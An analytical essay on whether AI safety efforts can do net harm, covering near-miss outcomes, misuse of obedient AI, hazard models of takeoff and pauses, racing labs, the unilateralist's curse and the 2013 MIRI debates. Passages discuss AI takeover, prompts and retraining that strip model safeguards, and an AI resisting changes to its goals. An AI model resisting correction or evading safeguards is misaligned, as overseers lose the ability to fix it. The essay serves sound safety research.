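The attempt is worth making only if s is greater than m × W, so here W must be below 10. If W is 1, the attempt does almost as much good as if near misses were impossible. If W is 100, the attempt does as much harm as a 45-percentage-point fall in the chance of a good outcome.

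A reader can choose a value for W by comparing certain extinction with a gamble between a good outcome and a near miss. Someone who would only just accept the gamble with a 10 in 11 chance of a good outcome and a 1 in 11 chance of a near miss has a W of 10. Someone who would refuse it even at odds of 100 to 1 in favor of the good outcome has a W above 100 and should reject the attempt in the table.

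Views about suffering can change W enormously. If extreme suffering is as bad as extreme happiness is good, a near miss with as much suffering as the good outcome has happiness has a W of only 1. If it takes 100 units of happiness to make up for one unit of suffering, the same near miss has a W of 100. Center on Long-Term Risk calls this ratio a person's normative exchange rate. Some people think no amount of happiness could make up for the worst suffering, which makes W infinite. They would have to reject any attempt that adds any chance of a near miss, and perhaps almost every other action too, since few actions are certain not to add such a chance.

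The baseline matters too. The table gives ordinary failure a score of 0, but an indifferent AI might also cause suffering after people were gone. If ordinary failure scores −U, the attempt is worth making when

s(1 + U) > m(W − U).

With W = 20 and U = 0, the attempt in the table does harm. If U is 2, the left side is 0.15 and the right side is 0.09, so the attempt does good. If people who care only about suffering score the good outcome 0, they should support the attempt when a near miss is less than 11 times as bad as ordinary failure. Someone who opposes alignment research on these grounds has to believe that indifferent AI would cause far less suffering than a near miss.

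The least certain number is m, which nobody knows to within a factor of ten. A cost-effectiveness model by the research group Rethink Priorities includes a chance that safety work backfires, and *Assessment of AI safety agendas* quotes its placeholder values. In the model, a large project to prevent misaligned AI has a 97.3% chance of doing nothing. If it has an effect, there is a 70% chance that the effect is good and a 30% chance that it is bad, and a bad effect is 30% as large as a good one. On these figures, backfires cancel about 13% of the expected benefit. But the model counts only the risk of extinction. If bad effects were more than 2.3 times as large as good ones, as they could be if some were near misses, the project would do net harm.

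Researchers can also try to lower m. In *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, Yudkowsky (2017) proposes keeping an AI's design far from any design that could produce a fate worse than death. For example, an early AGI shouldn't contain an exact description of human values unless its makers are sure it will pursue them as intended. Gloor recommends AIs that people can still correct, and a first system that makes the world more stable without representing all our values. If such caution cut s from 5% to 4% and m from 0.5% to 0.05%, the break-even value of W would rise from 10 to 80. People with very different views about suffering could then support the same attempt.

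### When an obedient AI serves the wrong people

An attempt can also end badly if the AI does exactly what someone wants. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung describe a trade-off between misalignment and misuse. A misaligned AGI might take over, but nobody could rely on it to carry out a long plan. An AGI that reliably obeys is useful to anyone who controls it, including someone who wants to be a dictator. Comparing C with S − B could miss a permanent dictatorship, which might not count as a catastrophe as defined here because some humans would still be in control.

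In principle, alignment need not make misuse easier, because nobody could use an AGI that gave weight to the interests of everyone who matters morally to oppress the rest. But present techniques work for many goals. A developer can use human feedback to train a model to refuse dangerous requests, and someone else can use the same method to train it to accept them. A little further training can often remove a model's safeguards. Users of a closed model may only be able to look for prompts that get past its safeguards, but its developer or anyone who steals it can retrain it, and anyone who downloads an open-weight model can retrain that. A government could also force a developer's staff to retrain a model.

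Suppose there is an 80% chance that people keep control of AGI, and a 10% chance that someone then uses it to seize power permanently. The AI takes over in 20% of cases and a dictator does in 8%, for a total of 28%. If alignment research raises the chance of keeping control to 90%, the figures become 10% and 9%, for a total of 19%. Misuse becomes slightly more likely, but the research is clearly worthwhile unless a dictatorship would be far worse than an AI takeover. The benefit would disappear, however, if the research also made misuse so much easier that the chance of someone seizing power with a controlled AGI rose from 10% to 20%.

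Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think some influential alignment techniques probably increase the chance of catastrophic misuse, but they call this speculative and don't think it justifies giving up on alignment. They see more promise in work that makes a model's behaviour stable under attack, and in methods for containing a model that may be misaligned. Rules such as requiring outside testing before release could reduce the risk of both misuse and misalignment, because they don't make a model more obedient to whoever controls it.

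Some remedies for a near miss make misuse easier, because people who can correct an AI's goals can also replace them with worse ones. An AI that resisted such changes would be harder to misuse, but its makers would also find it harder to correct their own mistakes. How correctable an AI should be therefore depends partly on who will have the power to change it. A method that is safe when used by a company under close outside supervision may be dangerous when used by an unaccountable government.

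## Putting numbers into the comparison

The examples so far mostly add and subtract percentage points, which gives wrong answers when risks are large. If two independent dangers each have a 60% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one of them does is 84%, not 120%.

It is easier to add hazards. The hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. Hazards from different sources add together, and so do hazards at different times. If they add up to H, the chance of catastrophe is

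1 − e^(−H).

The exponential comes from multiplying the chances of surviving many short periods in a row. A hazard of 0.01 a month adds up to 0.12 over a year and 1.2 over ten years, so the chance of catastrophe is 11% in the first year and 70% over the decade. In the example of the two dangers, each 60% chance corresponds to an H of 0.916. These add up to 1.833, which gives a combined chance of 84%.

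The same proportional cut in hazard can lower risk by very different numbers of percentage points, depending on the starting risk. Removing a tenth of all hazard lowers a 75% risk by 3.7 points, a 10% risk by about 1 point and a 99% risk by only 0.6 points. The drop in percentage points measures the benefit of the work but is a poor guide to how effective the method is.

### Risk from waiting and risk from advancing

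State risks build up for as long as people remain in a dangerous situation, while step risks, also called transition risks, come from moving to a new situation. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) takes this distinction from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. It gives asteroid strikes as an example of a state risk and the creation of the first superintelligent AI as an example of a step risk. Delaying that AI leaves humanity exposed for longer to asteroids and to dangers from other technologies that the AI might have prevented.

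*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) works out how the speed of progress affects each kind of risk. For state risk, the hazard at each level of technology is multiplied by the time people spend there. If a level carries a hazard of 0.02 a month and people pass through it in six months, it adds 0.12 to the cumulative hazard, H. If they take a year, it adds 0.24, and the chance of catastrophe at that level rises from 11% to 21%.

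Slower progress lowers transition risk each month but makes the transition last longer. If the hazard rate is proportional to speed, the total risk is the same at any speed. If the hazard rate rises with the square of speed, halving the speed halves the total risk. This could happen if running several risky experiments at once is more dangerous than running them in sequence.

So slowing down increases state risk, and by itself it reduces transition risk only if fast progress is disproportionately dangerous. The usual argument for delaying AI is instead that people will use the extra time to make it safer.

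Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the rate of technological growth that minimises risk "is typically positive and may easily be high". Stopping growth is not safe if a dangerous technology already exists, since even a 0.1% risk of catastrophe each year gives a 63% chance of one within a thousand years. Growth can bring protective technologies sooner, and a richer society is willing to sacrifice more for safety.

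This is weaker support for faster AI than it may seem. In the 2024 version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner consider speeding up every sector, including protective technologies. They also give an example in which safety policy improves with time, however fast technology moves. In that example, speeding up technology can turn a finite cumulative hazard into an infinite one, which makes catastrophe certain in the long run. AI is closer to that example if safety research mostly needs years of work than if it mostly needs better AI systems to study.

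### A model of the dangerous period

Three papers from October and November 2026 combine state risk, transition risk and safety research in one model. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) follows a leading AI company through what Gan calls the takeoff period, which runs from when AI fully automates software engineering to when it outperforms top human experts at virtually every intellectual task.

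The company divides its computing power among customers, capabilities research and safety research, and the total doubles every six months. Capabilities research goes twice as fast with four times the computing power. It also speeds up as the AI improves, because the AI helps with the research. Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge, K, that lowers the hazard of every later system by the same proportion. At any moment the hazard rate is

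(state risk + transition risk × speed) × e^(−K).

Adding 0.69 to K halves the hazard.

At Gan's "full speed", half the computing power goes to capabilities research, 5% to safety and 45% to customers. The takeoff period then lasts 18 months and has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe, so H is 1.386. Half of this is state risk and half is transition risk. About three quarters of the hazard comes in the last three months. By the end the hazard rate is 1.2 a month, and one more month at that rate would carry a 70% chance of catastrophe.

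Gan takes the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals for regulation from a group that forecasts AI progress. Other estimates are much lower. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5% to 10%, and a forecasting group that gave a 25% chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100. Those figures should be somewhat lower than the 75%, because they don't assume a full-speed takeoff.

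The model also needs a figure for how well safety research works. The AI Futures Project judged that the risk would fall to about 40% if outside assessors estimated each company's risk and the government capped it. Gan treats these measures as a 12-month pause at the start of the takeoff period, during which safety research continues at its usual share. A 40% risk means an H of 0.511. The pause itself adds 0.018 because even the first system is slightly dangerous, so the year of safety research has to reduce the original 1.386 to 0.493. For that, each month of research must remove 8.3% of all later hazard.

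Gan acknowledges that nobody has measured how much hazard a given amount of safety research removes. The 8.3% is a guess about research based on a guess about regulation, and the regulation might work for reasons other than research, for instance because assessors stop companies from building the most dangerous systems. These models can therefore show which assumptions a conclusion depends on, but they can't establish which conclusion is true.

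### When a delay helps

In Gan's model, the value of an extra month is how much a month's research reduces future hazard, minus the state risk of waiting. At the start of the takeoff period, research removes 0.119 and waiting adds 0.002, so a one-month pause lowers H by 0.117. From about month 16, a pause does more harm than good, because the current system is already dangerous and little hazard remains for new knowledge to reduce.

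A year-long pause works best at the start if the company moves the computing power for capabilities research into safety, which cuts the risk from 75% to 15%. But that assumes early research will protect equally well against much stronger systems. If early research loses half its value by the end of the takeoff period, and stronger AI makes safety research up to three times as productive, the best time to pause is month 9 and the risk falls only to 27%. These assumptions are close to Amodei's view that a pause in 2023 would have come too early to teach researchers much.

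Slowing down can raise the risk if developers learn nothing from safety research. In one of Gan's cases, a company limits capabilities research to 7.7% of its computing power, which stretches the takeoff period to 30 months. The risk rises by 5.4 percentage points because the company spends longer with dangerous systems without learning anything.

A year-long pause near the start still lowers the risk by 4.7 points in that case. The company's computing power keeps growing during the pause, so the company passes through the most dangerous levels faster when it resumes. This result is fragile because it assumes that transition risk rises only in proportion to speed and that the danger ends with the takeoff period. Others worry that unused computing power would make the restart more dangerous.

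Gan also asks whether a regulator could guarantee both a limit of about 0.05 a month on the whole industry's hazard rate and a maximum delay of one year. To meet the hazard limit, safety knowledge would have to make the final system's state risk 57 times lower. At the fitted productivity, this takes at least 17.2 months with all computing power devoted to safety, and the company has 30 months in total. So if safety research is less than 57% as productive as Gan's estimate, no rule can meet both limits. Gan finds a plan that meets them if productivity is at least 69% of the estimate. The company spends a year only on safety, then follows the full-speed path while putting all its spare computing power into safety. At 69%, this leaves an 8% risk of catastrophe.

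### What more safety research buys

Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, considers a company that moves computing power from its customers to safety research. Raising the safety share from 5% to 14.8% cuts the risk from 75% to 58%. Taking the same amount of computing power from customers cuts the risk to 51% if most of the extra safety research comes early, when its results can protect against more of the later danger. If the initial risk is 25%, it falls to 16%, or to 14% with most of the extra research done early.

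The 5% starting share is an assumption, but it may be roughly right. Gan cites Anthropic's estimate that safety research used about 6% of its research computing in one week of 2026. Almost tripling the share speeds up learning by only about 36%, because Gan assumes that half of all learning needs no dedicated computing power and the other half has diminishing returns.

The benefit depends heavily on how productive safety research is. These are Gan's results for a safety share of 14.5%, with the reductions in hazard worked out from them:

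| Productivity compared with the fitted value | Risk at full speed | Risk with more safety research | Reduction in hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter | 97.9% | 96.8% | 12% |
| Half | 93.5% | 88.4% | 21% |
| The same | 75.0% | 58.1% | 37% |
| One and a half times | 51.1% | 30.7% | 49% |

The risk at full speed changes from row to row because a company at full speed also does some safety research. At a quarter of the fitted productivity, the extra research removes 12% of the hazard but lowers the risk by only about 1 percentage point. The hazard is then so high that a 12% cut rarely prevents catastrophe.

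Gan also tests a case in which computing power used for safety research advances capabilities a fifth as much as the same amount used for capabilities research. The extra safety research then cuts the risk from 75% to 58.7%, compared with 58.1% without this effect. The difference is small because the extra safety research makes capabilities advance only about 2% faster. The case includes only the direct technical effect, not the investment and new competitors that safety work may attract.

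Each unit of computing power moved into safety research removes 25% more hazard if the company takes it from capabilities research instead of customers, because AI also advances more slowly and safety knowledge has longer to build up. This advantage disappears if the productivity of safety research is below about 16% of its fitted value. If safety research teaches nothing, moving computing power into it from capabilities research raises the risk.

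### When several companies share the danger

Both of those papers consider a single company. In Gan's model of racing labs, each company bears only part of the danger that its speed creates. Three companies get through the takeoff period in 18 months, with a 75% risk. If they all had to follow the common rule that maximized their joint profits, they would cut capabilities research to 0.06% of computing power, the takeoff period would last 69 months, and the risk would be 6%. If the rule could delay them by at most a year, the risk would be 47%.

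If one company adopts the 0.06% share alone, its rivals cut their own share from 50% to 35%. This lowers the risk to 57%, achieving only 27% of the full rule's benefit. Requiring every company to spend 25% of its computing power on safety lowers the risk slightly more, to 54%. The companies respond by raising capabilities research from 50% to 75% of their computing power, which leaves none for customers. Gan therefore doubts that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, will slow the race. The accord provides for safety controls and audits but sets no limit on speed.

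The gap between racing and the common rule depends on how dangerous full speed is. If the risk at full speed is 25%, the common rule lowers it to 3.8%, a reduction of 21 percentage points instead of 69. Gan also chose the strength of competition so that racing companies would spend exactly half their computing power on capabilities research. The model can show what such companies would do under different rules, but it isn't evidence that real companies are racing this hard.

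### One comparison by hand

A much simpler calculation can show when safety work does net good. If the risk is again 75%, or an H of 1.386, and safety work cuts all hazard by 10%, H falls to 1.248 and the risk to 71.3%. If its side effects multiply all hazard by 1.11, they cancel the benefit, because 0.9 × 1.11 is about 1.

Now let careless developers produce 60% of the hazard and adopt none of the safety work. The 10% cut applies only to the other 40%, so total hazard falls by 4%. The risk falls to 73.6%, and side effects that multiply all hazard by 1.04 are enough to cancel the benefit. A larger careless share therefore leaves less room for backfire. Changing one or two inputs at a time gives:

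| Careless share of hazard | Cut for developers who adopt the work | How much careless developers benefit | Risk afterwards, without side effects | Rise in all hazard that cancels the benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | – | 71.3% | 11% |
| 60% | 10% | Not at all | 73.6% | 4% |
| 60% | 10% | Half as much | 72.5% | 8% |
| 60% | 30% | Not at all | 70.5% | 14% |
| 90% | 10% | Not at all | 74.7% | 1% |

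If side effects raise all hazard by 6%, safety work does net harm in the second and last rows and net good in the others. In the second row, it would become worthwhile if careless developers got half the benefit, or if the work helped careful developers three times as much. Making a method easy for careless developers to adopt can therefore matter as much as making it work better.

If side effects multiply the existing hazard, the starting risk doesn't affect whether the work reduces risk overall. Someone who puts the risk at 10% should expect much less benefit from the same safety work, but the break-even point in the second row is still 4%. The starting risk can change the result if side effects add a fixed amount of hazard. Suppose the work leads someone to found a new company that adds 0.02 to H. The safety work in the second row removes 0.055 from H if the starting risk is 75%, which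 more than offsets the new company, but only 0.004 if the starting risk is 10%.

The result also depends on whose hazard the side effects increase. If safety research cuts careful developers' hazard by 10%, false assurance that affects only those developers would then have to raise their hazard by 11% to cancel the cut, whatever the careless share. Uneven adoption raises careless developers' hazard instead, and with a careless share of 60%, a 6.7% rise cancels the benefit.

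Speed-up has a similar break-even point if its only effect is to leave less time for safety research. At Gan's fitted productivity, losing a month of research at the start of the takeoff period raises later hazard by about 9% for developers who would have used the results. A project that cuts their hazard by 10% therefore does net harm if it brings dangerous AI forward by more than about five weeks. The careless share doesn't affect this figure, because the amount of safety research makes no difference to developers who ignore it. Halving the productivity of all safety research doesn't change the figure much either, because it halves both the project's benefit and the harm from each lost week.

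Whether careless developers add more risk than safety research removes still depends on who would replace them. If careful developers would build the same systems with half the hazard, replacing the careless ones would lower H from 1.386 to 0.970 and the risk from 75% to 62%. In that case, careless developers add about 13 percentage points of risk. Before side effects, the safety work in the second row removes 1.4 points. It removes 0.7 points if side effects raise total hazard by 2%, and adds 0.6 points if they raise total hazard by 6%.

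A 10% cut without side effects would remove more risk than careless developers add only if those developers accounted for less than about 17% of the hazard. If safety work instead halved the hazard of everyone who adopted it, that threshold would rise to 50%.

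## Checking the estimate for bias and missing effects

Small errors in the inputs to these calculations can reverse the result. Suppose again that careless developers produce 60% of the hazard. A researcher believes that a new method will cut the other developers' hazard by 10%, and that its side effects will raise all hazard by 3%. Total hazard would then fall by about 1%, so the work seems worth doing. But if the method cuts the other developers' hazard by only 6%, total hazard rises by about 0.5%.

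The people who know enough to supply figures for the estimate are often the ones doing the work. Their careers, reputations or the value of their company shares may depend on the answer. Even without these interests, people who think a project is worthwhile are more likely to join it.

### The argument over MIRI's view of its own work

In the 2013 LessWrong discussion *How does MIRI Know it Has a Medium Probability of Success?*, a reader asked why Yudkowsky thought MIRI had a medium chance of success. Yudkowsky answered that hardly anyone else was working on the problem, so a little effort might achieve a lot. Another reader objected that MIRI could make progress and still fail, because it had only one chance to get the design right and was racing people with an easier task. Yudkowsky said he didn't know how to estimate the chance of doing something that looks impossible, and preferred to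 work on the hardest part of the problem.

Much of the argument was about inside and outside views. Someone taking the inside view judges a plan by its details, while someone taking the outside view asks how often similar attempts (the reference class) have succeeded. Yudkowsky thought people were using reference classes to dismiss ambitious work without examining it. He said the same reasoning would have ruled out Google, Apple and several of his own projects, such as a popular Harry Potter story that brought people to MIRI. But a few surprising successes don't refute the outside view. If 100 ambitious projects each have a 2% chance of success, about two should succeed, and most people will hear only about those two.

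Carl Shulman, then a research fellow at MIRI, accepted that some people are far more likely to succeed than their reference class suggests. He had expected great things of Mark Zuckerberg before Facebook existed, because of Zuckerberg's intelligence, ambition and record. He wanted similar positive evidence from Yudkowsky. Overconfidence is common among both failed and successful entrepreneurs, and Shulman said Yudkowsky had sounded just as sure before his failures. Shulman would have been impressed if a small MIRI team had made two advances as big as Judea Pearl's work on causal networks, or if independent judges had found MIRI's workshops many times more productive than other researchers.

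Yudkowsky replied that MIRI shouldn't publish such advances, and that academics were poor judges of new ideas. Both replies may be right, but a donor who accepts them has no way to tell an exceptional team from an overconfident one.

Shulman also noticed that Yudkowsky's opinions on many separate questions, such as how hard AGI is and how competent other researchers are, all implied that MIRI was more important. If six unrelated answers were each equally likely to favour MIRI or not, the chance that all six would favour it is 1 in 64. The pattern suggests a common cause, which could be bias or a single correct insight. Shulman still thought MIRI had reduced the risk, but by much less than ten percentage points.

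Wei Dai worried that a project meant to reduce risk could increase it. He argued that an enormous potential benefit can justify a project with a tiny chance of success only if the project does no harm when it fails. Suppose a project has a 1% chance of removing 50 points of risk, for an average reduction of 0.5 points. If it also brings dangerous AI forward by six months, and each year lost adds 1 point of risk, the harm cancels the benefit.

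Yudkowsky was unconvinced that MIRI's work could have negative effects on average. Wei Dai answered: "Every AGI researcher is unconvinced by that, about their own work." A researcher's confidence is therefore weak evidence that their work does good. Suppose 99% of researchers whose work does good are unconvinced that it does harm, and so are 95% of those whose work does harm. Learning that a researcher is unconvinced should then raise a 50% chance that their work does good only to 51%. But their confidence is no reason to think the work is harmful. One participant complained that it was odd to put someone who works on making AI benevolent in the same class as someone who expects benevolence to take care of itself. Wei Dai said he hadn't meant to, and was only explaining why Yudkowsky's confidence shouldn't persuade anyone else.

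Yudkowsky also pointed out that an outside view could favour AGI researchers, because most scientific research does good and complete backfires are rare. Wei Dai mentioned a different reference class, research that might lead to new weapons or engineered diseases. Neither class is obviously the right one, and the answer depends largely on which one is used.

### The comparison with philosophers

Wei Dai usually put Yudkowsky in the reference class of philosophers who think they have solved a problem. He set out the comparison in *Outside View(s) and MIRI's FAI Endgame*, also in 2013. A Friendly AI would need answers to questions about values, decisions and knowledge, and those answers might govern the world permanently. Philosophers have very rarely settled such questions. Even if a team was unusually good at philosophy and had an 80% chance of being right on each of ten independent questions,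 it would have only an 11% chance of being right on all of them.

Wei Dai took his rules for using the outside view from Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser, the people he was criticising. Yudkowsky had written that the outside view works best on problems with similar causes, where people tend to be too optimistic and meet unexpected trouble. Muehlhauser had recommended combining several reference classes, giving more weight to the more relevant ones, and then adjusting for the details of the case. Wei Dai asked what other classes or details would lead to a more hopeful answer.

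One commenter answered that philosophy's record looks worse than it is, because people start calling a philosophical problem science once they solve it. Wei Dai thought this happened mainly to problems whose solutions people can check by proof or experiment, and that they can't check solutions to the problems Friendly AI depends on in this way. Yudkowsky argued that the true answers would be short once the confusion was gone. Wei Dai replied that the answer to whether P equals NP, a famous open problem in computer science, is a single yes or no but is still hard to find.

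Yudkowsky also said that philosophers' failure to agree about free will told him little about his own chances, because they worked so differently from him. He would have worried more about a failure by Gary Drescher, whose approach resembled his. Choosing a reference class by similarity of approach is legitimate, but a class with one member provides almost no evidence of how often people succeed. Wei Dai said his fear about the problems was that Yudkowsky would "solve them incorrectly while thinking that you've solved them correctly", not that he would fail to solve them.

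Christiano doubted that anyone had to solve these problems first, because people might build AIs that leave them in control and able to correct mistakes, and keep working on the philosophy afterwards. If that is possible, the comparison with philosophers counts strongly against fixing an AI's values permanently but only weakly against most alignment research today. Wei Dai replied that people who don't care about such safeguards would deploy new AI first and gain an advantage, which is similar to the later argument about uneven adoption.

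### Whether a careful team would stop

Shulman hoped that a small, careful team would set very high standards of proof and abandon any design it couldn't show to be safe. Wei Dai had already questioned this in *How can we ensure that a Friendly AI team will be sane enough?* Members might overrate their own ability, be reluctant to waste years of work, or come to depend on their status as Friendly AI researchers. If the team did give up, some members could leave and start their own project using what they had learned.

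Readers suggested having a separate group of testers look for faults, as on one NASA software project, or having rival teams attack one another's designs, as cryptographers do. Such checks would probably help, but Wei Dai pointed out that they would multiply the cost and slow the team down relative to people unconcerned with safety. Muehlhauser had suggested protecting unpublished results with security like the Manhattan Project's. Wei Dai thought that would be expensive too, because attackers have the advantage.

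Muehlhauser replied in 2013 that MIRI was still years from having a team that could build anything. He didn't think even Yudkowsky would go ahead if evidence mounted that the attempt had a good chance of producing a nearly Friendly AI. He also thought working on the problem was the best way to learn how hard and dangerous it was. Wei Dai worried less about Yudkowsky than about the other people MIRI was drawing in. If MIRI later decided the work was too dangerous, he asked, "how do you get everyone to stop?"

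Later events partly support both of them. MIRI never built an AGI and later turned from technical research to campaigning for a halt, so a team can change course. But by then large companies were building advanced AI, and MIRI couldn't stop them. A promise to stop therefore reduces the risk from a project's own system much more than the risk from ideas and people that have already left the project.

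Bias can affect critics too. In *Cynical explanations of FAI critics (including myself)*, Wei Dai concluded that he couldn't trust any critic of Friendly AI, including himself, and he didn't think Yudkowsky's side reasoned much better. Discounting only the supporters' estimates would therefore leave the critics' bias in the result.

### When the most optimistic group decides

Even unbiased people can collectively do too much. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider several well-meaning groups, any of which can take some step alone. Each estimates the step's value with random error and acts if the estimate is positive. The step happens if even one group approves it, so the most optimistic group decides for everyone. The paper's historical example is Thomas Austin, who released a few rabbits in Australia in 1859,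 something many other people could have done earlier but hadn't.

If the true value is V, and F(x) is the chance that a group's error is below x, the chance that at least one of N groups approves is

1 − F(−V)^N.

Suppose a project is worth −1, and the errors in groups' estimates of its value follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 2. A group approves the project if its error is above 1, which happens 31% of the time. With two groups, the chance that at least one approves is 52%, and with ten it is 97.5%. On average, the groups that approve believe the project is worth about +1.3, an overestimate of 2.3. This happens even if nobody is self-interested or biased, because groups with low estimates don't approve.

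The unilateralist's curse applies to steps that one group can take alone but that affect everyone, such as publishing a dangerous result or funding a new AI company that other funders have turned down. It applies less to ordinary research jobs, where each extra person adds a separate small effect, though the people who take those jobs will still tend to be the ones who overrate them.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest several remedies. If the ten groups vote and at least six must approve, the chance that the bad project goes ahead falls from 97.5% to about 5%, but the vote would also block a project worth +1 about 17% of the time. If the groups can't talk to one another, each can require a higher estimate before it acts. With a threshold of about 2.6 instead of 0, the bad project goes ahead 31% of the time, the same as if only one group could decide, and the good one 91% of the time.

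These remedies work only if the groups' errors are at least partly independent. Ten safety organisations that read the same forums and hire one another's staff may all make the same mistake, which a vote among them won't correct.

The same problem can prevent good projects when any one group can block them. Suppose a pause in AI development would be worth +1 but needs six companies to agree, and their errors are as large as before. Each company refuses 31% of the time, so at least one refuses 89% of the time, even if they all care only about the common good.

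One objection is that progress often comes from people who defy the majority. Daniel Ellsberg, for example, leaked the Pentagon Papers although most colleagues with the same access would probably have opposed it. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that a vote that included the public might have supported Ellsberg. The choice of voters also matters for AI safety. Most AI researchers in 2000 would probably have seen no point in research on the dangers of superintelligence. A vote among safety researchers today would leave out nearly everyone the results affect.

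### When even the direction is unclear

Correcting for optimism isn't enough if nobody can tell whether a project does more good than harm, a problem philosophers call cluelessness. Hilary Greaves, in *Cluelessness* (2016), gives the example of helping an old lady across the road. This slightly delays other people, changing which children they conceive and what those children go on to do. Such effects don't fade with time and are unlikely to cancel out exactly. If an act has 10,000 independent effects of size 1, each as likely to be good as bad, the total will on average be about 80 away from zero.

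But before acting, we have no more reason to expect these effects to follow from helping than from walking on. They cancel in expectation, so we can decide by the effects we can foresee. Greaves calls this simple cluelessness. Complex cluelessness arises when we have reasons to expect both good and bad effects and don't know how to weigh them. Greaves considers it a pressing problem for people trying to do as much good as possible. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that the distinction fails and that the problem is worse than Greaves believes.

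For much safety research, we seem to have specific reasons to expect both good and bad effects, so we can't assume that they cancel out. For example, a better way to control AI might prevent a takeover, but it might also speed up the release of a flawed system or help a dictator.

Doing nothing has unknown effects too, so unknown effects alone aren't a reason to do nothing. A funder who rejects a safety project still influences where the project's researchers go next, perhaps to a company that builds more capable AI. If we can't compare the unknown effects of acting and not acting, they give us no reason to prefer either.

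Karnofsky, who objected to MIRI's plan in 2012 and now works at Anthropic, has applied this kind of doubt to himself. In a July 2025 interview for 80,000 Hours, *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, Rob Wiblin asked him whether AI safety projects were more like 60% or 51% likely to do good. Karnofsky thought the odds were "worse than 51/49" if one counts effects on the very long-run future, and accepted that his own overall impact might be negative. Wiblin thought 60/40 was more realistic for the next few decades, and Karnofsky largely agreed. Karnofsky has a large financial stake in Anthropic because his wife co-founded it. His doubt is somewhat more credible because this stake gives him a reason to think well of safety work at AI companies.

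If a project has a 60% chance of doing good and a 40% chance of doing harm, it does good on average unless the harm would be more than 1.5 times as large as the benefit. At 51/49, it does harm on average if the harm would be more than about 4% larger than the benefit, and nobody can estimate harm or benefit that precisely.

When the odds are this close, finding out more before acting can be worthwhile. Suppose a project has a 51% chance of removing 10 points of risk and a 49% chance of adding 10. Going straight ahead removes 0.2 points on average. A preliminary study that correctly predicts whether the project would add or remove risk only 60% of the time raises this to 1.1 points, if people drop the project whenever the result is unfavorable. This supports Muehlhauser's case for learning by doing, provided the study is much less dangerous than the project. Wei Dai objected that MIRI's way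 of learning had the same side effects as the work itself.

### Harms that estimates leave out

*A brief list of ways AI safety efforts could be net negative* (Schmied, 2026) includes speed-up and false assurance, along with several harms that are easier to overlook. The checklist below combines them with others from Karnofsky and from commenters on Schmied's list.

| Possible harm | What to ask before starting |
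|---|---|
| Political division | Will a campaign turn people against AI safety, or make it the cause of one party? |
| Conflict between states | Could a policy make war between great powers more likely? |
| Change in who holds power | Will a few people gain control of AI, or will dangerous models reach more people? |
| Hostile AI | Could the way people control AI systems lead those systems to treat people as opponents? |
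| Harm to AI | If AI systems can suffer, will the method hurt them? |
| Lower standards | As the field grows, will its members become less honest or think less carefully? |
| A better approach abandoned | Will the project draw people away from something that would have worked? |
| Extreme acts | Could warnings persuade someone that violence is justified? |
| Neglect of other dangers | Would the same people otherwise have worked on a more urgent threat? |
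| Lost credibility | If a predicted disaster doesn't come, will people ignore later warnings? |

Schmied omitted lost credibility from his main list because he thinks few safety researchers now predict disaster with much confidence. He also omitted uneven adoption, partly because Anthropic has taken the lead. He doubts that stories about evil AI in training data could do much harm, since later training changes models so much. OpenAI's experiment with documents about badly behaved AIs fits this view, though other experiments have found that stories can affect models' behaviour.

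Some of these harms don't belong in B, because they don't change the chance of a catastrophe as defined here. For example, a method for controlling AI could lower that chance and still be wrong to use because it makes billions of AI systems suffer. An assessor should record such effects separately.

A list that contains only harms will make any project look bad, so the assessor should look equally hard for neglected benefits. Schmied himself gives about a 60% chance that AI safety work has done net good so far, and says new evidence could easily change his mind. In the comments, Anthony DiGiovanni warns that the effects we can think of are a tiny, biased sample of all the effects. If so, even a list of harms and benefits that looks complete may lead to the wrong conclusion.

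Two reviewers can roughly estimate how many side effects they have both missed by listing them separately and comparing the lists. Publishers check proofs for errors this way, according to a commenter on Wei Dai's post about Friendly AI teams. If one reviewer finds 12 side effects, the other finds 10, and 8 are on both lists, the estimated total is 12 × 10 / 8 = 15. Together they have found 14, so about one is missing. If only 3 are on both lists, the estimated total is 40 and about 21 are missing. The true total is probably higher than the estimate, because reviewers tend to notice the same obvious effects and miss the same obscure ones.

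### Choosing work when the direction is in doubt

One way to choose between projects is to prefer those with fewer ways to backfire. Suppose one project should remove 1 point of risk, but has five possible side effects, each with a 10% chance of adding 1.5 points. Another should remove 0.4 points, and has one possible side effect, with a 10% chance of adding 0.5 points. Including side effects, the first removes 0.25 points on average and the second removes 0.35. If every side effect is twice as likely as estimated, the first adds 0.5 points on average, while the second still removes 0.3.

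In the 2013 discussion, Yudkowsky asked Wei Dai what he would do instead of MIRI's research. Wei Dai favoured:

- research on strategies for getting safely through a period of very rapid AI progress
- efforts to enhance human intelligence
- persuading a government to use large-scale intelligence enhancement to take an unbeatable lead in technology
- research on problems that probably don't bring AGI closer, such as consciousness and ethics
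- warning the public and academics about the dangers of AGI

He chose these largely to avoid speed-up, but the checklist includes other concerns. Giving one government an unbeatable lead could provoke a war or let it dominate everyone else. Smarter people might also build AGI sooner. Public warnings can attract builders as well as critics, as Yudkowsky's publicity probably did. Research on strategy and philosophy seems to have the fewest ways to backfire, particularly if researchers can show a few critics the results before publishing.

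Counting the ways a project can backfire isn't enough, because a project that achieves nothing has very few. An essay on ethics that removes 0.001 points of risk and cannot backfire is a worse choice than a project that removes 2 points and adds 1. The case for the essay is stronger if the other project's estimate comes only from its own staff, or if nobody could stop that project once it had started.
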